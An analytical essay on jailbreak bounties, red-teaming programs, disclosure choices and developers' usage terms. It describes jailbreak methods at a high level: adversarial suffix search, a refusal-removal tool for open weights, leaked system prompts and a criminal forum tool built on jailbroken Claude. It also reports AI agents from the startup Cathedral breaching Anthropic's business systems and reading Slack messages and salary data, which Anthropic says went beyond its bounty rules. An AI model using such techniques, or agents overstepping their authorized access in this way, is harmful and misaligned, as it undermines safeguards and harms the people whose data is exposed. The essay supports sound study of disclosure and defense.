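Developers also invite outsiders to explore a model without offering a prize or setting fixed questions. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes that company's process. OpenAI first decides which risks concern it and recruits people who know those subjects. It then chooses which versions of the model they will see, gives them instructions and a way to record results, and turns their findings into tests it can repeat automatically.

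For GPT-4o, released in 2024, OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages. They found that the model's voice mode could sometimes start imitating the user's voice. A bounty for universal jailbreaks would not have paid for this finding, because the testers had not tricked the model and no one had thought to write a test question about it.

The paper also acknowledges drawbacks. Testing covers only one version of a model, and the next may behave differently. It also takes a lot of time and money. Invited experts see a product before their competitors do, and their reports may be dangerous to publish.

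Microsoft has a newer program, the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) introduced it in July as a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts. Regional experts could find weaknesses that other testers overlook, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language or miss a local form of abuse.

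The government testers who received Anthropic's classifier scores worked more closely with the company than most invited experts do, with daily contact at critical stages. Anthropic argues that long cooperation lets outsiders learn a system well enough to find complicated flaws, and that public bounties complement this work. A two-week contest probably can't replace sustained cooperation.

Anthropic also runs a program for security professionals, which it expanded in October 2026. People who pass its vetting can test the company's most powerful models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

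### What a jailbreak earns

The usual maximum for a universal jailbreak is $25,000, which is well above the $4,660 that curl paid for its worst bug in years but below what AI companies can pay for flaws in their own software. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported in November that a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT could now earn a base bounty of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. A multiplier for well-written reports and a loyalty scheme can bring the total to about $172,000, nearly seven times the top jailbreak prize.

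OpenAI seems to want more outside security work generally. Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that the company was also planning an AI-assisted security sprint with outside researchers.

These are maximum rewards, and most researchers will get much less. Hacktron, a security startup, received $6,500 for its work in September 2026, about a quarter of the top jailbreak prize. OpenAI's increase came two months later and, on average, more than quadrupled the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical bugs. Someone skilled in both areas now has a stronger reason to look for software bugs.

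How the money is divided also matters. A medium-severity software bug earns a medium-sized reward, but a jailbreak test with one prize pays nothing to a tester who gets answers to nine of its ten questions, unless the developer chooses to. Anthropic's public trial paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of work, or roughly $15 an hour if the participants had shared it equally, but nearly all of them got nothing. In Anthropic's previous bounty, a single full prize of $15,000 would have come to $5 per hour worked.

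Professionals can't plan an income around those odds, so the claim that payment attracts skill is only partly right. The prizes attract people, but many of them must take part for the challenge, a reputation or the chance of paid work later.

The main security bounties often exclude jailbreaks, so they don't make up for this shortfall. The 7 May 2026 version of Anthropic's bounty covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, while jailbreak reports go to a separate email address.

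### Who is left out

The programs pay for finding only a small share of the ways a model can fail. The researcher who found dangerous dieting advice in 30 of 400 conversations has measured a failure rate rather than found a universal jailbreak, and her result doesn't fit a biology bounty or the Fable 5 program. She might get help through an invited program, but only if the developer has already decided that eating disorders are a priority.

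Selection also favors people with a track record. Anthropic asks applicants for proof of skill, which is reasonable when testers will handle questions about weapons, but newcomers to the field can't provide it. The Arena's beginner challenges are the best solution to this so far. Anthropic's security bounty also excludes residents of countries under US sanctions, whatever their skill.

A journalist or an academic may qualify for a developer's program and still stay away, because her job is to publish. A developer can also refuse or drop a tester who has embarrassed it. There is no evidence here that any of these programs has done so, but none offers the independent review of applications that Longpre and colleagues asked for. These programs can add to the work of independent researchers but can't replace it if the developer decides who counts as an independent researcher.

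### What confidentiality covers up

Non-disclosure terms hide more than the attack method. Under OpenAI's biology bounty terms, a winner would need permission even to announce that she had won, so the public might learn that the bounty took place but not that the safeguards failed. Protecting people from the technique doesn't justify hiding the result, because OpenAI could publish the number of successful attacks without revealing how they worked, as Anthropic did after its public trial.

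A tester who has signed away the right to discuss a universal jailbreak also can't warn the other companies whose models it works on. Anthropic's policy on software flaws has a good rule for this. Researchers may report similar vulnerabilities to other organizations, and Anthropic promises never to try to stop them. But the policy excludes jailbreaks, where being unable to warn others is a worse problem.

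Under the same policy, Anthropic supports a researcher's right to publish but asks her to wait for its written confirmation first. The policy sets no date for that confirmation, so researchers have no equivalent of Project Zero's deadline. OpenAI requires anyone who reports a security incident to share the information "unconditionally", which seems to rule out reporting in exchange for a publication date.

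A dispute in May 2026 shows that confidentiality can cause problems even when everyone in a program wants to improve security. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets selected organizations use Mythos, a model the company had held back from general release, to look for flaws in software. Critics worried that the terms kept warnings inside a small group of large companies. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* quotes Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, who wrote that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks.

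Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic revised the terms that month to let partners share their findings under the usual norms of responsible disclosure. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* adds that the partners may now talk to other companies, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public. An Anthropic spokesperson said that participating organizations had requested the original protections.

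These were ordinary software bugs. A jailbreak is harder to fix, so telling journalists about one could do more harm. But that objection doesn't apply to telling a rival developer's safety team. A bounty could make that one exception and keep its other terms.

### When nobody wins

A developer's report of thousands of hours of testing with no universal jailbreak is real but limited evidence of robustness. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of three per 1,000 hours, there would still be about a 5% chance (e^−3) of finding none in 1,000 hours. So the Fable 5 bounty rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than one jailbreak every 333 hours. The 3,000 hours of testing on Anthropic's first classifiers rule out only rates higher than one every 1,000 hours.

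Attackers can put in far more time than that. During Anthropic's public trial, volunteers spent 1,000 hours about every two days. If 10,000 people each spent one hour on a model that takes about 333 hours of work per jailbreak, they would find about 30 jailbreaks, though many might use the same trick.

The calculation also assumes that the bounty's testers are as good and as persistent as real attackers, and it doesn't cover questions that weren't on the exam. A technique that gets a model to do one very dangerous thing can fall outside every definition of universal. This is one reason a bounty with no winner could have given a true result even though a jailbreak reported later was serious enough to take Fable 5 offline.

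Public claims of success need checking as well. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a researcher announced that he had jailbroken it. According to Kovacs, Anthropic reviewed the examples and concluded that some of the replies hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A bounty's judges would have caught this before anyone else heard the claim. But Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product, and an outsider would have needed the logs to dispute its verdict.

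### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026 a startup called Cathedral tested the same kind of rules in Anthropic's security bounty. It targeted Anthropic's business systems rather than a model, but the argument that followed was about what a bounty allows and who decides.

Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to companies and the US government. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reported that Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Citing the *Washington Post*, Tangermann (2026) writes in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages.

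Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off the access the same day.

凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws partly on the *Washington Post*, gives both sides' accounts. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, not fully following the bounty's rules and not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. The intruders had seen some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations, model weights or AI system code. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice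 in security research. It saw the findings as a warning that weaknesses in ordinary office software can endanger even the most advanced companies.

The bounty rules of May 2026, which Anthropic may have changed by October, partly support each side. Anthropic allows a researcher to exploit a flaw as far as is "minimally required" to prove it exists. Someone who claims they can read a company's Slack messages has to show at least one. But Anthropic also tells researchers to avoid the contents of communications unless they come across them by accident, to keep no data, and to report any they see. Whether Cathedral complied depends on how much its agents opened and what its report left out, and neither is clear from the public accounts.

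Getting in through another company's product adds a difficulty, because Anthropic can't give permission to attack a supplier's software on the supplier's behalf. Anthropic's older *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excluded systems that third parties own or run. The May text of the bounty that later replaced it doesn't state this exclusion. It does mention a discretionary $100 for flaws that third parties fix, which suggests that Anthropic expected some reports of this kind.

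Both parties had a stake in how the public saw the intrusion. Cathedral, valued at $1.4 billion, sells protection against this sort of attack, while Anthropic had an embarrassing lapse to explain. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the *Washington Post*'s request. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better. He did not have to decide whether Cathedral had broken the rules. Under the May policy, only Anthropic decides that, and legal protection depends on its decision.

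## The cases for publishing, limiting and withholding potent jailbreaks

A researcher who finds a jailbreak outside a developer's program has signed no confidentiality agreement, so she decides how much to publish. She can release the whole method, including working prompts or the code that generates them. She can describe the finding but leave out anything readers could use immediately. Or she can share the method only with the developer. The choice matters most for potent jailbreaks, which could give someone real help with a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack.

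### What each side argues

People who favor full release argue that attackers will work out the method anyway, that defenders can't prepare for an attack they haven't seen, and that hiding a weakness doesn't remove it. AI researchers made this case in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared a flood of fake reviews and fake news. As Shevlane and Dafoe recount in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile.

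Published attacks can also become tests. 0din, the Mozilla program that buys jailbreaks, normally restricts its full reports, but it made *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak* public because a related test was already part of two free scanning tools, Nvidia's Garak and Microsoft's PyRIT. Anyone who runs a chatbot can use those tools to check it. But the test has to contain a version of the attack, so releasing the test also gives attackers something they can use.

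Another argument for publishing is that results must be reproducible. If nobody else can repeat a jailbreak, the developer can dismiss it, and other researchers can't tell a reliable technique from a few lucky replies.

Secrecy can also protect a careless developer, because a private report is easier to ignore than a public post. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training program MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

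Barton-Cooper nevertheless opposes posting powerful jailbreaks openly. He explains why in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), written with Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers. They argue that criminals could use such a jailbreak to collect dangerous information before the developer blocks it. They would keep full prompts and harmful replies confidential, but let researchers describe their work at a high level after a fix or at the end of a disclosure window. Governments and other affected developers could learn of the jailbreak earlier.

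The strictest position is to withhold the method even after a fix, as Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks requires unless the company consents to disclosure. There is a serious argument for this. According to FAR.AI's technical report, its testers seldom copied public prompts word for word, because developers block the ones that circulate widely. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Leaderboard* that the underlying mechanism carries over, and a tester can build it into a new prompt. A researcher who publishes the mechanism but not the prompt is therefore withholding the part that stops working first, and if the mechanism gives access to weapons advice, a skilled attacker may need nothing more.

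Withholding has the same cost as a bounty's confidentiality terms, since other developers and the public stay uninformed.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to choose between these positions case by case. They ask how much a publication would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

The first consideration about attackers is whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or by learning it from one another. Researchers often add that another team would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe tell them to disregard this, since a whole field could use that argument to justify publishing anything. They advise an author to ask instead what decision she would want every researcher in the field to make.

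Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Publication therefore most helps people who can apply a method but not discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". In a hypothetical group of 100 people who want to misuse a model, five would find the jailbreak unaided, 15 more could rebuild it from a general description, and all 100 could paste in a finished prompt. Publishing the description would give the jailbreak to 15 new people, and publishing the prompt would give it to 95. Leaving out the prompt would thus keep the jailbreak from 80 people, even with the mechanism public.

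For defenders, the framework's factors are whether they already knew about the problem, how many people will work on it once they know, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it is to get that fix to everyone who needs it. These factors tend to favor disclosure for ordinary software, because a patch usually removes the flaw and often installs automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, building by building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

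Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. That reason applies less well to jailbreaks, which exploit weaknesses in a product that somebody maintains, so their framework is more useful here than their conclusion. The framework leaves out the other benefits of open science, which they say should count in any final decision.

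### A jailbreak for a hosted model

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak for a chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers.

1. Would attackers find it anyway? That depends on how well the developer has defended the model. In FAR.AI's tests, an attacker with the right tools could find a universal jailbreak for the weakest model for about $58, and would probably need more than $14,000 for either of the two strongest. Hiding one technique for the weakest model protects almost nobody, since attackers can cheaply find another. For the strongest models, secrecy protects something valuable.
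2. Could they use it? Almost anyone can paste in a prompt. A description of the mechanism demands more skill.
3. Can defenders act on it? Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Gleave came to this view recently. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview, introduces him as having been "fairly bearish" about such defenses.
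4. How widely does the fix spread? It reaches every user of that model at once but does nothing for other companies' models.

A private report gives the developer the same prompt that publication would, so the developer can act without publication. Full release helps defenders only through other people, such as rival developers with the same weakness, researchers who study it, and customers who put pressure on a company that has done nothing. The researcher could also reach rival developers privately. So for a potent jailbreak, the framework supports sending the working prompt to every affected developer and publishing a general account later. Releasing the prompt before a fix is hard to justify unless the developer has had a fair chance to act and ignored it. Even then, a public announcement without the prompt can provide most of the benefit.

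The result for step 1 is awkward because a published jailbreak does the most damage to the developer that has invested most in its safeguards. But that developer is also the most likely to fix the flaw quickly.

### A method for downloadable weights

People who download a model can modify it as well as prompt it. Positive Technologies' *A tool for bypassing LLM censorship has been released publicly* (2026) describes a tool that removes refusals this way. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, announced the tool in February 2026.

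Some attackers could retrain the model themselves without the tool. The tool helps people who lack that skill, but it may not give them everything they want, since Positive Technologies warns that changing the weights can lower the quality of replies or make the model invent things.

Defenders are in nearly the same position as the locksmiths, since nobody can recall the copies already released. Publication helps defenders only with later models, which the developer can make harder to alter or train without dangerous material.

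Whether to publish a jailbreak for a downloadable model depends on the model's abilities. If the model can provide little useful information about weapons, publishing a way to remove its refusals does little harm, and other researchers can learn from the method. If the model could help someone make a nerve agent, publishing an easy-to-use tool for removing its refusals is much worse than publishing a jailbreak for a hosted model of the same ability. A researcher can often demonstrate a method on a weak model without releasing a version tuned to a strong one.

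A researcher should also check whether the method works on hosted models. In the best-known jailbreak paper, researchers developed attacks using downloadable models and then used them on ChatGPT.

### The 2023 paper that released its code

In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) presented a program that automatically searches for a string of text that, when added to a forbidden request, makes a model likely to answer. Until then, people had devised most jailbreaks themselves. The program searched using small downloadable models, but the strings also worked on hosted models whose internals the researchers couldn't see. Matt Fredrikson, one of the researchers, now runs Gray Swan.

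The researchers tested several strings on each of 388 harmful requests. At least one string succeeded for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. They suspected that the attack worked so well on GPT-3.5 partly because one of their small models had been trained on ChatGPT's replies.

Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, then published the paper with its code and test requests. They believed it was important to disclose the research in full, arguing that the technique was simple, that similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and that any dedicated team could have found it. Because many hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating, they judged that publication would add little harm "for the time being", though they expected the risks to grow as models began to act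 on their own.

They also expected the examples in the paper would probably stop working, because the developers had been told. But at least one still worked on release. Willison (2023), a software developer and blogger, tried it on ChatGPT on 27 July and got the result the paper described.

Other researchers soon used the code for defensive work. In 2023, Robey and colleagues developed a defense called SmoothLLM, based on the finding that small random changes to the text usually stop attack strings from working. Mazeika and colleagues included the attack in HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark for comparing attacks and safeguards. They needed new attack strings for each model they tested, so a description alone would have been less useful to them. In 2026, Timm and colleagues still cited the method as an example of a more powerful kind of attack that their own tests left out.

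This is good evidence that releasing code can help defenders. It is weaker evidence on whether the release helped attackers, since nobody seems to have counted misuse of the code, and the authors' main reason for expecting little harm depended on what models could do in 2023. Releasing code that jailbreaks a model capable of carrying out a cyberattack would need a new argument.

### What conferences ask of authors

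Academic conferences generally expect authors to tell the affected companies and then publish enough for others to check the work. In its recent calls for papers, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has treated a disclosure window of 45 to 90 days before publication as ethically sound. In 2025, USENIX Security began requiring authors to discuss the ethics of their work and to share their code and data or explain why they couldn't.

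NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors state on a checklist whether they have described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. They may answer no if they justify it.

An author with a potent jailbreak can therefore submit the paper without the prompts, but she has to persuade reviewers who may see less evidence than usual. The rules leave most of the judgment to the author and reviewers.

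### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny usually announces jailbreaks publicly, often within days of a model's launch. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models and offered $500,000 in a contest for reporting new risks. Dataconomy's *new openai models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reported that Pliny posted his jailbreak publicly instead of submitting it. His post listed methamphetamine, a Molotov cocktail, the nerve agent VX and malware among the results.

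A private report could not have fixed the copies already downloaded, but it could have helped OpenAI with its next model while revealing less to the public. Pliny's post let the public quickly check OpenAI's own tests, which had found the new models about as resistant to jailbreaks as its earlier o4-mini.

Pliny also claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 in June 2026, but Anthropic rejected the claim. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) accepted that someone had bypassed the model's restrictions on cyberattacks, but his short post doesn't settle the dispute. Outsiders needed enough of the method to repeat the test, and the method is the part most likely to help an attacker.

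According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Pliny also published what he described as Fable 5's system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Anthropic has not confirmed that the prompt is genuine.

In July 2026 Pliny departed from his habit and withheld one technique because he worried that releasing it could lead to more model bans. Anthropic had recently been forced to switch off Fable 5 and the related but more restricted Mythos 5 for everyone, because the US government had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to both, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic described the jailbreak behind the order as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

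This is a different reason for secrecy from the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave give. Someone who wants open access to powerful models may now keep quiet because publication could lead to everyone losing access to the model, even if the technique would help very few criminals. Withholding also prevents outsiders from testing how potent the technique was or whether developers have since blocked it.

### Publishing the cost of a jailbreak

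On its leaderboard, launched on 29 July 2026, FAR.AI publishes how hard each model is to jailbreak but withholds the working attacks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. They tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The requests covered biology, chemistry, explosives, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks.

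To save money, the researchers tested the combinations in three stages. For each subject, they first tried every combination on eight requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half. They then tried these on 24 new requests, again keeping those that succeeded on at least half. Finally, they tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the subject and counted any that succeeded on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks.

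| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok in at least one subject. For cyberattacks alone, a random search for a universal jailbreak of Grok would cost about $24.

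The companies received an unredacted report before publication. FAR.AI also offers it on request to governments, safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers. The public version describes the kinds of techniques and shows shortened example replies. In its launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says it withheld some attacks.

Shevlane and Dafoe write that publication can help defenders by giving them an insight they lacked or by raising the alarm. Publishing a price raises the alarm without providing the attack. That seems right for this case, because according to FAR.AI every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and defenses already exist in other companies' products. The developers of the weaker models needed a reason to spend money more than a new insight.

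Criminals can use the leaderboard to choose which model to attack, which is an argument against publishing it. But if one in 16 random combinations works against a model, people would soon have found the weakness without the leaderboard. The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

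When checked against human judgments, the automated judges that produced the counts missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other replies. They also didn't assess whether the answers were accurate enough to help anyone, so a universal jailbreak in the table may sometimes yield inaccurate instructions.

The zeros call for more caution, because finding no working attacks in 1,000 random combinations is consistent with a true rate of up to about three in 1,000. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so if the sample was representative, as many as 300,000 could work. FAR.AI also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which are among the most powerful.

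*Policy Pulse* reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. The institute works with companies on defenses and says it has jailbroken every model it has tested. It publishes some of its research, and has shared information on its website about an automated jailbreak method that works on the strongest deployed safeguards. So a government body with close ties to developers also sees some value in telling the public about a potent attack.

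### Whether criminals use published jailbreaks

The argument for withholding depends partly on whether criminals read what researchers publish. There is good evidence that criminals want jailbreaks and share them with one another, but much less evidence that they get them from researchers.

The most detailed case comes from Cato CTRL, the research unit of a security company. Mascellino reports in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (2026) that a user called Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum on 31 March, describing six ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Another forum user confirmed that the methods worked. By 21 June, Trim was advertising a commercial tool, built on jailbroken Claude, that scanned websites for weaknesses. He said he had bought access to Claude from a reseller for $4.

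Trim also said that part of the tool came from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. This is the closest link between the tool and a jailbreaker's public release, but there is no evidence that Trim used the copy Pliny posted. Cato believes that knowing a system prompt's exact wording helps an attacker work around it. That is plausible, but Cato sells security products, and much of its account relies on what a seller told his customers. Mascellino names no victims of the tool.

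Even so, the case is relevant to Shevlane and Dafoe's first question. Trim gave other criminals a jailbreak in a tutorial, without help from an academic paper, which weakens the argument for keeping simple techniques secret. Trim also recommended other companies' models for requests that Claude refused. This supports FAR.AI's concern that an attacker blocked by one model will move to a weaker one.

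The evidence about terrorism is more alarming but less direct. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, trains members in jailbreaking to help them repair weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. If these reports are right, keeping a potent technique secret could matter a great deal, but they don't show where the group's techniques came from.

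The worst outcome, a major terrorist attack aided by AI, has not yet happened. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* that developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern, and they make nine predictions about how the first might happen. The lack of past attacks is weak evidence about the danger from newer, more capable models.

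Developers are best placed to find out how much publication contributes to misuse. They could search their logs for prompts that closely match a published jailbreak and compare how often people used them before and after its release. This search would miss attackers who used the same technique in their own words and anyone running a downloaded model, but even a rough count would be better evidence than either side has now.

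## Whether usage terms and account bans deter independent research

Safe-harbor advocates say that developers' usage terms and account bans prevent much independent jailbreak research. Defenders usually argue that the rules stop abuse and that developers rarely use them against researchers.

Researchers can receive very few of a developer's bans and still face a high risk of being banned. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 accounts ask a chatbot for weapons advice, and 100 of them belong to researchers. The developer can't tell the two groups apart and closes one account in five. Only 20 of the 2,000 bans fall on researchers, so the developer can truthfully report that 99% fall on other users. But each researcher had a 20% chance of losing her account. If she ran five such projects, each with the same risk, her chance of at least one ban would be 67% (1 − 0.8^5).

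### What the terms forbid

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* in force since 12 November 2026 forbids users to intentionally bypass guardrails, "e.g., jailbreaking or prompt injection", without Anthropic's prior authorization. The clause gives no procedure for getting it. The obvious way is to join one of the company's bounties, such as the HackerOne program for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5.

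The policy also exempts security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test, but only from its rule against breaking into computers and networks. The exemption covers using Claude to test a client's server but doesn't clearly cover testing Claude itself.

The researcher with the dieting questions might break these rules even without a jailbreak. The policy's examples of promoting eating disorders include "requesting methods for restriction, purging, or compensatory exercise", and she may have to request exactly that in her tests. Anthropic invites users to report harmful replies, including bad dieting advice they come across, but looking for such advice systematically may violate the policy.

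xAI, whose terms now carry the name SpaceXSI, has stricter wording. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, forbids "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection". "Adversarial prompting" could mean almost any test designed to make a model fail. The exception is for members of an official red team and people with the company's "official written consent". An earlier version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* asked only for its "official blessing". Written consent is probably harder to get, but a researcher who has it can prove it.

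OpenAI warns in its *Usage Policies* that people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access or face other penalties. Researchers who test its models can at least cite the safe harbor that it extended in 2024 to research on "model issues".

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that Google, Meta and Midjourney also prohibited many of the techniques used in published jailbreak research. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Meta's bug bounties now cover catastrophic risks, which gives researchers one permitted way to study them.

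Rules on automation matter to researchers who want to run 1,000 conversations. SpaceXSI forbids access by unauthorized bots or scripts and prohibits getting around its rate limits. Anthropic forbids automated account creation and the use of several accounts to avoid detection. A paid API should be safer because it is designed for automated requests, but the prompts still have to comply with the policy.

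Neither Anthropic's list of universal prohibitions nor SpaceXSI's policy forbids publishing test results as such. But SpaceXSI bans "scraping, harvesting or reselling" outputs, which might apply to a researcher who releases a large dataset of replies. An xAI enterprise agreement makes beta products confidential, so a customer who finds a flaw in one may not be free to describe it.

### From a blocked reply to a closed account

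Anthropic's real-time safeguards can block a single reply, while a separate team monitors use and can act against the account. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or slow, limit, suspend or close the account. Its policy now states that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

That sentence is useful because the software has given users a different impression. In April 2026 Graham Helton, a security practitioner, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for interesting patterns in some new settings for git hooks, scripts that the version-control program git runs automatically. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) recounts that Claude Code returned an error message that his request "appears to violate our Usage Policy". A cautious researcher might well stop there.

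Anthropic also needs less evidence to act against a user than it once did. An earlier, undated version of its *Usage Policy* allowed it to act if it learned that a user had violated the rules. Now it can act if it suspects that a user may have. However, the current list of penalties begins with a warning, which the earlier list lacked. A researcher who is warned first has a chance to explain herself or apply for authorization.

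Appeals are the weakest part of the process. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that, as of 2023, only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies. That figure is old, but SpaceXSI's current policy allows penalties up to termination and mentions no appeal.

A banned researcher can't safely use a colleague's account. Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through another account and anyone else from giving them access, so the colleague could lose their account too.

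### The documented bans

In the best-known case, the artist Reid Southen tested the image generator Midjourney. He and Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, concluded in an article that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Longpre and colleagues report that Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen without warning or explanation and didn't refund him. They write that such losses quickly reach hundreds of dollars.

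Southen co-wrote both the article and the paper that reports the suspensions, so this is his side of the story. There is little reason to doubt that he lost his account, since he would know. Why Midjourney suspended him is less clear. The timing fits retaliation for embarrassing findings, but it also fits an attempt to stop him from generating images that could get the company sued. Because his findings were about copying rather than safeguards, the case is poor evidence of how Midjourney treats jailbreak researchers.

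Longpre and colleagues also say that Midjourney changed its terms to penalize such research. The clause they quote, the warning about costly copyright infringement, is narrower because it applies only to users who infringe "knowingly". Still, a tester who deliberately tries to produce copies of famous images would have reason to worry about it.

The paper withholds most details of the other suspensions it mentions to keep the researchers anonymous. It calls Midjourney the most frequent offender but gives no counts. Outsiders cannot check what the researchers had typed or whether they got their accounts back. The paper also says that OpenAI's enforcement is often lax, which helps the developers' case, even though its authors had good reason to say the opposite.

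Helton's case doesn't add to the list of bans. He describes a blocked request, not a closed account.

### Measuring research that never happened

Deterrence is harder to document than account bans. At least the provider and the account holder have a record of a ban, but a student who reads the usage policy and picks another thesis topic may leave no record.

Longpre and colleagues report from informal conversations that many researchers wait for someone else to go first, then copy what that person did without being penalized. Some share sensitive findings only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues do not quantify this deterrence. MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems* links HackerOne's AI safe harbor to the same fear of lawsuits and bans, but gives no figures for either.

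Surveying active researchers wouldn't solve the problem, because the people most affected have already left. Suppose 100 people want to test models. The terms scare off 40, and 12 of the remaining 60 avoid a sensitive subject. A survey of the 60 would find that the terms had affected 20% of them, but the terms had affected 52% of the original 100. A survey could also overstate the effect, since people who have lost an account may be more willing to answer questions about bans.

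A better survey would draw its respondents from a list unrelated to red-teaming, such as everyone who presented at a large machine-learning conference. Before mentioning usage terms, it would ask them whether they had dropped a project in the past year and why.

Another way to look for deterrence is to see which models researchers choose. Longpre and colleagues say that most of the research in 2024 was on Meta's downloadable Llama models or on OpenAI's models. If bans deterred researchers, we would expect them to favor Llama, because they can run it on their own computers without an account that could be closed. But they also have other good reasons to use Llama, since they can inspect it and it doesn't change in the middle of an experiment. OpenAI's models had the most users, which is a reason to study them. If bans did push researchers toward Llama, the result would be fewer papers about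 models such as Claude or Midjourney rather than fewer papers overall.

OpenAI's 2024 change to its safe harbor offers a possible test of whether usage terms deter research. If they do, the share of papers on OpenAI's models should have risen afterward relative to the share on models from companies that made no such change. New model releases would complicate the comparison, but public data would be enough to make it.

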